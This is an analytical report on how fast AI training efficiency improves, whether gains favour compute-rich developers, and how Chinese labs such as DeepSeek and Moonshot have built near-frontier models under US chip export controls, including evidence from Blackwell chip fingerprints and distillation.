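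Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the published rate is too high. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent on data, β, is about 0.37, but in the 2024 equation it is about 0.04. On a first pass, that would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high. Dividing the continuous growth rate behind "3 times a year" by nine leaves about 13% a year. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Epoch AI's review, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

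Developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models with an equation that gives each major developer its own level of efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. After allowing for these differences, they found that the progress all developers shared between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute, or 3 to 4 times as much each year. This is some evidence that the usual figure is not wildly wrong. Yet their regression shows no shared gain between models released from late 2023 to early 2024 and those released after mid-2024, which fits poorly with a steady yearly rate. They left out reasoning models, which may account for some of the later progress.

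Data on post-training are even scarcer. Scher's compute figures generally cover only pre-training. If a developer improves a model through reinforcement learning, the calculation includes the higher score but not the extra compute, so the whole gain looks like software progress. Scher thinks the omission is small for most models in the sample, though not for Grok 4. Studies that cover only pre-training instead understate software progress, because they leave out the savings from reasoning training. The main published estimate of the post-training trend is Anthropic's figure of a factor of 3 per year, which the company called informal and did not explain.

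### A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. The table also shows how many H100 chips could finish the run in 90 days, assuming that each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed.

| Years from now | FLOP at a rate of 3 | H100s for 90 days | FLOP at a rate of 10 | H100s for 90 days |
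|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 10^23 | 32 |

If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million today. In three years it would cost about $5 million at a rate of 3, which a well-funded start-up could pay, or $140,000 at a rate of 10, which a university department could pay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar also improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which would more than halve both costs over three years. A single H100 could do the run in 90 days about nine and a half years from now if the rate of 3 held, or about four and a half years from now if the rate of 10 did.

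A small organisation would need more than the money for the final run. It would also need to know the new methods, some of which developers keep secret. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold saving among major developers, with private methods contributing about as much as shared ones. A newcomer with only the shared methods would have achieved a saving of about 7.5-fold. The methods would also have to work in small runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measures to methods that help large runs more. If the saving came from distillation, the organisation would need access to a stronger model.

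It would also have to pay for staff, data and experiments, and then for running the model. The experiments can take far more compute than the final training run. Scher thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic misuse, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Running costs matter more to an organisation with many users, especially if its model reasons at length.

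## Who gains most when algorithms improve?

If every developer adopts a method that triples what a chip can do, a developer with ten times a rival's chips still has ten times the effective compute. On a chart of loss against compute with logarithmic axes, such a method shifts the whole line left without changing its slope.

Scale-dependent innovations change the slope as well, usually by raising the exponent α in the scaling law. If α rises from 0.05 to 0.06, a run of C operations with the new method does as well as a run proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, with the old one. A tenfold compute gap then has the same effect as a gap of 10^1.2, or about 16-fold, under the old method. The richer developer's reducible loss goes from 11% below its rival's to 13% below.

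According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), researchers commonly believed that changes to a model's design could at best shift its scaling curve without changing the slope. The paper reports two changes whose savings grow with scale, one of which enlarges the model during training.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The main evidence that past progress made the line steeper comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. The paper compares the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer processes all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But it compares every token with the others, so the work grows with the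 square of the text's length. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this overhead makes Transformers impractical at low compute and that their advantages emerge in larger models.

Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. At about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much.

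A developer at the larger of those scales has 30 times the compute of one at the smaller. When both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the larger developer's effective compute, meaning the compute LSTMs would need to match its results, grows by a factor of 26, and the smaller developer's grows by a factor of 6.3. The ratio between them therefore rises from 30 to about 124 (30 × 26 / 6.3).

Neither developer has more chips than before, and the gap between them is still 30-fold in Transformer terms, but having 30 times the compute now brings a larger benefit. Gundlach and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.094 for Transformers, and the two efficiency gains imply an exponent of about 0.066 for LSTMs. Thirty times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 27% with Transformers, compared with about 20% with LSTMs.

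The team then extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the level of its trend line for notable models in 2025. (The largest runs were already about a thousand times bigger.) At that scale, all the improvements since the LSTM combine to give a 21,400-fold saving. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 846, and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes nearly 10. Together, these two account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add.

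The second change, known as Chinchilla scaling, corrected a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and training data should grow at the same rate. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two recipes work about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but at the frontier, using the newer one is as good as having at least ten times the compute.

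The other methods helped much less. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. Separate tests of each change suggested that the four together would improve efficiency by a factor of 3.4, but the actual factor was 1.3, and it stayed about the same as compute increased.

Small developers have therefore seen slower progress than the usual estimates suggest. Forethought calculates that a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025 would have gained a factor of 155 in efficiency, nearly all of it from the Transformer, compared with 21,400 for one who kept up with the trend in compute. Efficiency doubled about every 13 months for the first developer and every 7 months for the second. This also affects forecasts of how soon a small organisation could train today's frontier model. As the compute needed falls, better methods help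 less, so a 3- or 10-fold yearly reduction might not last. The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues doesn't capture this, because it assumes that better methods add the same capability at every level of compute.

### Methods that work on small models

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until models are large. Among the compute-dependent innovations, they estimated from published results that the Transformer was worth a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, were worth a factor of 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods they reviewed were each worth less than a factor of 2.

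They then tested several methods on two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. In the table, a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Authors' classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (marks each token's position) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
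| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (skips some comparisons between tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention's score understates its benefit because the method reduces training time rather than the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

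In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarises the study, which he co-wrote, and reports a combined gain of about 3.5 for a 165-million-parameter model. In the study itself, that figure is for the 50-million-parameter model, and the gain on the larger model was only about half as large. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would help small developers more than large ones and narrow the gap between them. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run would have taken about 600,000.

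Josephson also writes that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. That figure comes from the survey of published results, since neither compute-dependent method in the experiment beat the baseline at either size. The share also depends on how the gains are measured. Multiplying the survey's lowest estimates gives a factor of about 670 for the three largest compute-dependent methods and 2.8 for the compute-independent ones. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach's team used, the compute-dependent share is about 86%, close to their 91%.

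Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 times at 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If it does, Gundlach's team understated how much progress has favoured large developers.

Better data may instead help most at low compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an account of training experiments at up to 10^19 FLOP, suggests that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor data. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering data helps at low compute but hurts at high compute.

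### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformers in Gundlach's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs used less than 10^17. Epoch AI calls it heroic to extend such results by five orders of magnitude, and notes that Gundlach's team had little compute for larger tests. Over that range, small errors in the slope also greatly change the estimate. A line through the two measured gains, 6.3 and 26, reaches about 18,000 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and implies a Transformer exponent 1.42 times the LSTM's. If the true ratio were 1.3, the gain would be only about 2,900. That would still heavily favour large developers, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

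The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

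Their experiments did not cover data or post-training, which have driven much of the recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner. But nobody has published a clean measurement of how the efficiency of reinforcement learning changes with compute.

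*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts Gundlach's finding but offers another explanation for it. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. Developers who expected a shortage might have looked for different methods and found them. If so, the historical record reflects researchers' goals more than the limits of what was possible, and it is a poor guide to how a country cut off from chips would fare.

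Small developers need not stay behind forever, even if larger models gain more from better methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how cheap AI systems catch up with expensive ones, and its results would not change under that assumption. Secret methods could slow the process considerably, but in the paper's model small developers still catch up eventually as long as the field shares some of its progress.

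### Finding the methods in the first place

Large developers may also be better at discovering methods that depend on scale, because small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods may work only at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

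Tom Davidson disputes that progress depends on large experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of a laboratory's compute. He also argues that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

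Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may occupy dozens or hundreds of H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 100 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations in a week. That is about one four-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but 24,000 times the largest run in Gundlach's study. At $2 an hour for each chip, the week would cost about $34,000. A university could pay for a few such experiments, but a thousand would cost $34 million. Sanderson and colleagues similarly argue that although anyone can test a compute-independent method with little compute, whoever has the most compute can test the most ideas.

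Davidson and Josephson could both be right, because Davidson asks whether the whole field would slow down and Josephson asks who would make the discoveries. The correction of OpenAI's 2020 advice does show that extrapolating from small experiments can fail, since researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested.

The history of the Transformer supports Davidson's view. Its inventors' two main models took about 3 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, by the estimates in Sanderson's paper, and already showed a large gain over older designs. A single H100 could now do the larger run in about 16 hours. The innovation that later helped large developers most therefore took little compute to discover by today's standards, and its inventors published it for everyone to use.

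Other methods also took little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found half of them using no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with only eight H100s. Barnett counts the methods but doesn't measure how much each contributed, so the half that needed little compute could account for a small part of the total gain. The compute behind the more demanding innovations has also doubled every year.

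Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to determine whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of research compute. In their basic model, it can. When they assume instead that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of frontier models, more labour can't make up for the shortage.

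## What have Chinese developers achieved with fewer chips?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose AI companies have skilled researchers, money and a huge home market. Their progress is the closest thing to an experiment in withholding compute, but an imperfect one because the restrictions kept changing. Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, until the United States banned that too in 2023. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration scrapped one set of controls in May 2025 and later relaxed others, allowing sales of the more powerful H200 with a 25% tariff. Chinese companies also got computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

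The severity of China's chip shortage depends on export policy and enforcement. The Washington think tank IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and many people took it as proof that a frontier model cost under $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figure as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished pre-training in less than two months.

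According to the report, this sum excludes earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. Post-training looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose training isn't counted in the total. Renting the same 2,048 chips for a year would have cost about $36 million. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complains that people compare the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

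Comparing final training runs is fairer. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times V3's total. V3, released five months later, scored slightly higher on the ECI (133 against 129, with overlapping margins of error). Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the difference in GPU hours comes from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, about an eleventh of the 405 billion that Llama uses.

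In January 2025, DeepSeek followed with R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It scored 140 on the ECI, a month after OpenAI's o1 scored 143. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, would have cost about $1 million at the rental price used for V3. OpenAI has not published o1's cost, so any comparison is rough, but if GPT-4o took as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, the reinforcement learning for o1 could have used up to about three times as much compute as R1-Zero's. According to thezvi, DeepSeek could keep up partly because reinforcement learning was still cheap at that stage.

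### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3's mixture-of-experts design divides most of its 671 billion parameters among small sub-networks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If V3 had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much computation. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

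Another method saves memory when the model is running. To write each new token, a Transformer uses stored information about all the earlier ones, and in a long conversation this cache can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and computes the details from it when needed. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which speeds up calculation and takes half the space. Finally, its engineers arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, which mattered on H800s because the connections between them are slow.

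DeepSeek published all of this, so developers with far more chips could use it too. V3 was therefore evidence that the compute needed for a given capability was falling, and weaker evidence that a company with few chips could overtake one with many more.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4, its next generation of models, in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. When handling a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per new token as the previous model, V3.2, and its cache takes 10% as much memory. Such savings matter most to a company that is short of chips for serving customers. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the best models in reasoning by about three to six months.

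Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K3* that the new design and better data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient in its use of compute as K2, from a year earlier. Moonshot has not published how much text it trained on, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates that pre-training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

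The table compares these models, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. The scores are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149 |
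| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 to 2.4 × 10^25 | 157 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, updated | July 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 154 |

K3 took about as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 did in 2023 and scores 31 points higher. The updated V4-Flash scores 21 points higher than V3 despite taking less pre-training compute. Cunningham notes that the July update did not change the model's size or design, and that the improvement over the April version came from further post-training. The table leaves out the compute used for that post-training, which may have been considerable.

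K3 was also close to the frontier. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released five weeks earlier, scored 162, about five points more than K3, and the margins of error barely overlap. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Some testers thought the scores understated the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that in the first independent tests, K3 did worse in advanced mathematics than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Moonshot had published no serious mathematics benchmarks.

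K3 was not especially cheap to use either, as Chinese models near the frontier had lost most of their price advantage. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4-Pro. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for its previous model.

### Traces of American chips

The makers of K3 and V4 probably used advanced chips, so the models are not strong evidence against the importance of those chips. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which require a licence for export to China. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier report had accused DeepSeek of running several thousand smuggled Blackwells, a claim Nvidia called far-fetched. In July the US government alleged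 that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

Technical evidence came in November from a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examines only the companies' published parameters. Before training, a chip fills a model with pseudorandom starting numbers, dividing the work among many parallel threads. In an example from Owen (2026), *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, the first of 48 threads fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while the first of 40 threads fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The number of threads depends on the chip's number of processor cores, which is 132 for Nvidia's older Hopper generation (the H100,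 H200 and H800) and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. Training overwrites most of the starting numbers, but faint traces survive, especially in parameters for words absent from the training data. DePue searched for the combination of starting seed and chip layout that best reproduced those traces.

The method matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, including V4-Pro, V4-Flash and K3, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and earlier models from the same companies to its Hopper chips. It correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. The best match expected by chance among some 6 trillion combinations was about 8 standard deviations, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

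DePue then estimated the size of each cluster from the model's active parameters and training data, assuming that each run lasted two to three months. K3 probably needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000, and V4-Pro 2,000 to 2,500. The same calculation for V3 gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. K3's cluster would have cost $150 million to $200 million to buy. A Blackwell B300 rented for about $7 an hour in late November. At that price, 2,500 chips for 75 days would cost about $32 million, nearly six times the famous figure for V3.

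DePue states most of the analysis's limits. It identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, but a company could have trained the model on another. It doesn't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A specially configured AMD chip could leave the same pattern, and DePue ruled that out only for V4-Flash, though he considers it very unlikely for the others. The estimates of cluster size are the least certain part of the analysis.

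Even so, a cluster of a few thousand chips is tiny by American standards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. But a final training run is a poor measure of what a company needs. Cunningham estimates that it may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Most Claude models of 2026 also took less than 10^26 FLOP, so their final runs may have been at most about four times the size of K3's. The American advantage in chips probably shows up more in how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve.

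### Training without Nvidia

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, is the closest to a test case for developing AI without Nvidia chips. It says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter model LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the published parameters. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP and 1.7 million chip-days. V4-Pro took about the same number of operations but, by DePue's estimate, about 170,000 Blackwell chip-days, a tenth as many.

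LongCat did worse than V4-Pro despite the equal compute. Cunningham places it near Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which score 143 and 145 on the ECI, while V4-Pro scores 149. The amount of compute can't explain that difference, so Meituan's methods, data or post-training must have been weaker. Poor chips may have contributed indirectly, because Meituan's had less memory than an H800 and the company designed the model around that limit.

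Chinese chips are more competitive at running models than at training them. In a leaked talk to investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham thinks this four-to-one ratio is fair for inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, but puts the ratio at eight or ten to one for training. He calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could finish a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, compared with 5 days for the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. To support the whole development programme, a company would need 50,000 to 100,000 Huawei chips for much of a year.

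Few Chinese companies could get that many chips. American controls on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce chips in bulk, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

### What the companies say

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both described chips as their main difficulty. Liang once said that the problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments, and IFP quotes him in arguing for tighter controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had therefore concentrated on basic research and efficiency. Both companies have reasons to stress the shortage, since it makes their engineering look better and adds to the pressure for looser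 controls, but they also spend heavily to get around it.

The evidence about Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba comes from third parties. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) relies on anonymous sources for Zhipu's difficulties and cites a New York Times report that another company operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

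Renting compute abroad became harder for Chinese companies on 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring them to have a licence to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Its recent releases have been about six months apart, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At the frontier's recent pace, a model that arrived six months late would be about seven ECI points further behind, which is more than the gap between K3 and Fable 5. However, the forecast concerns a complete loss of access, and the rule had been in force for only a week.

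### Do the controls work?

Chatham House, which doubts that export controls can hold China back, credits DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to artificial training data rather than to the most advanced chips. That description fits V3 fairly well, because V3 was trained on the H800, a weakened chip, but it doesn't fit V4 if DePue is right. Chatham House published its comment five days after V4 came out and more than six months before DePue's analysis.

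Supporters of the controls instead conclude from the same models that Chinese companies kept up because they were still getting American chips, so the controls were never properly tried. In 2025 testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited journalists who had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. IFP adds that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to the best chips.

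DePue's results weaken the claim that algorithms alone had replaced advanced hardware. But if 2,000 to 3,000 chips are enough for the final run of a model like K3, a government would have to stop very small shipments and rentals to prevent such a run, which makes Chatham House's doubts about enforcement look stronger. Controls have a better chance of limiting the tens of thousands of chips that a company needs for experiments and for serving customers. Cunningham similarly concludes that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models more than whether they can.

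A comparison among Chinese companies also suggests that the newest chips are not decisive. The newest Zhipu models that DePue could read still matched Hopper, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored 152 on the ECI, above two models that matched Blackwell, V4-Pro (149) and MiniMax-M3 (148). The method can't tell an H800 from an H100, so nobody outside Zhipu can say whether its Hopper chips were the weakened kind. The number of chips also matters, as well as the type.

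The effect of the chip shortage can't be measured directly, because there is no DeepSeek or Moonshot that could buy all the chips it wanted to compare with the real one. Zhang's remark implies that scarcity produced some of Moonshot's efficiency, but American companies with plenty of chips also found ways to train better models with less compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. As followers, Chinese companies could also learn from American models' published results and, through distillation, from their answers. They trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, but the scores alone can't show how much of that lag came from a lack of chips.

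Delays are also hard to interpret. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

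## Can followers make up for less compute by copying the leaders?

If defences against distillation did delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu was relying on American models as well as on chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A compute-poor developer, with about a tenth of a leader's budget, can compensate by inventing better methods than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones.

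### Inventing better methods

Of the three, only invention could put a follower ahead, but it would have to be very fast. To cancel a tenfold compute deficit in two years, a follower's yearly efficiency gain would have to be about 3.2 times the leaders' (the square root of 10). If the leaders' efficiency tripled every year, the follower's would have to rise 9.5-fold. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 was no faster than that of the field as a whole, by most estimates.

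Epoch AI concludes that the leaders probably invent faster, though a shortage of compute may also encourage invention. A company short of chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leader with an enormous training run loses more if an untested idea fails. But leaders can test far more ideas, and some of the best methods help large runs most. Epoch AI also points out that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Those discoveries may not have needed much compute, since the first Transformers took little to train, but companies with less compute still didn't make them.

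### Reproducing the leaders' methods

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it, partly because the copier already knows that it works. Seven months after DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute (1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, against 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2). It was also less accurate, scoring about 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones.

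Reasoning models spread faster, with several companies releasing their own within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The quickest imitator may have been Anthropic, which has plenty of compute. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

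Leaders can copy followers just as easily, especially when followers publish their work. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces K3's attention mechanism to ideas that academics helped develop and that appeared in late 2024. Recent models from Alibaba and the American company Nvidia use related designs. Researchers who change employers also carry ideas in both directions.

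Copying takes time as well. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader kept advancing. It would also need experiments to get the details right, and such experiments still cost MiniMax and Zhipu more than their final training runs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods can offset a tenfold gap in compute.

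### Training on the leaders' answers

Distillation lets a follower transfer what a stronger model has learned without finding out how its developer trained it. The follower collects the stronger model's (the teacher's) answers to many prompts, discards the poor ones and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest, one token at a time. The loss works as in pre-training, but the teacher generated the text.

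In the original, stricter form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and the loss is

loss = −Σ p · ln q

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 30%, the student learns that both words fit. A written answer contains only one of them. Outsiders usually see only the written answers, so they learn less from each one than the teacher's owner could.

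DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The table gives scores on a mathematics competition (AIME) and on the MATH and GPQA Diamond benchmarks.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
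| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples came to about 4 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That costs about $1,100 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier. Buying 4 billion tokens of answers at Moonshot's price for K3 would cost $60,000.

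Those sums leave out the student's own pre-training, which distillation doesn't replace. The 32-billion-parameter student comes closest to R1, but it uses nearly as many parameters for each token, so it saves little compute. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but gets only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would earn 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score more than a hundredfold. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model.

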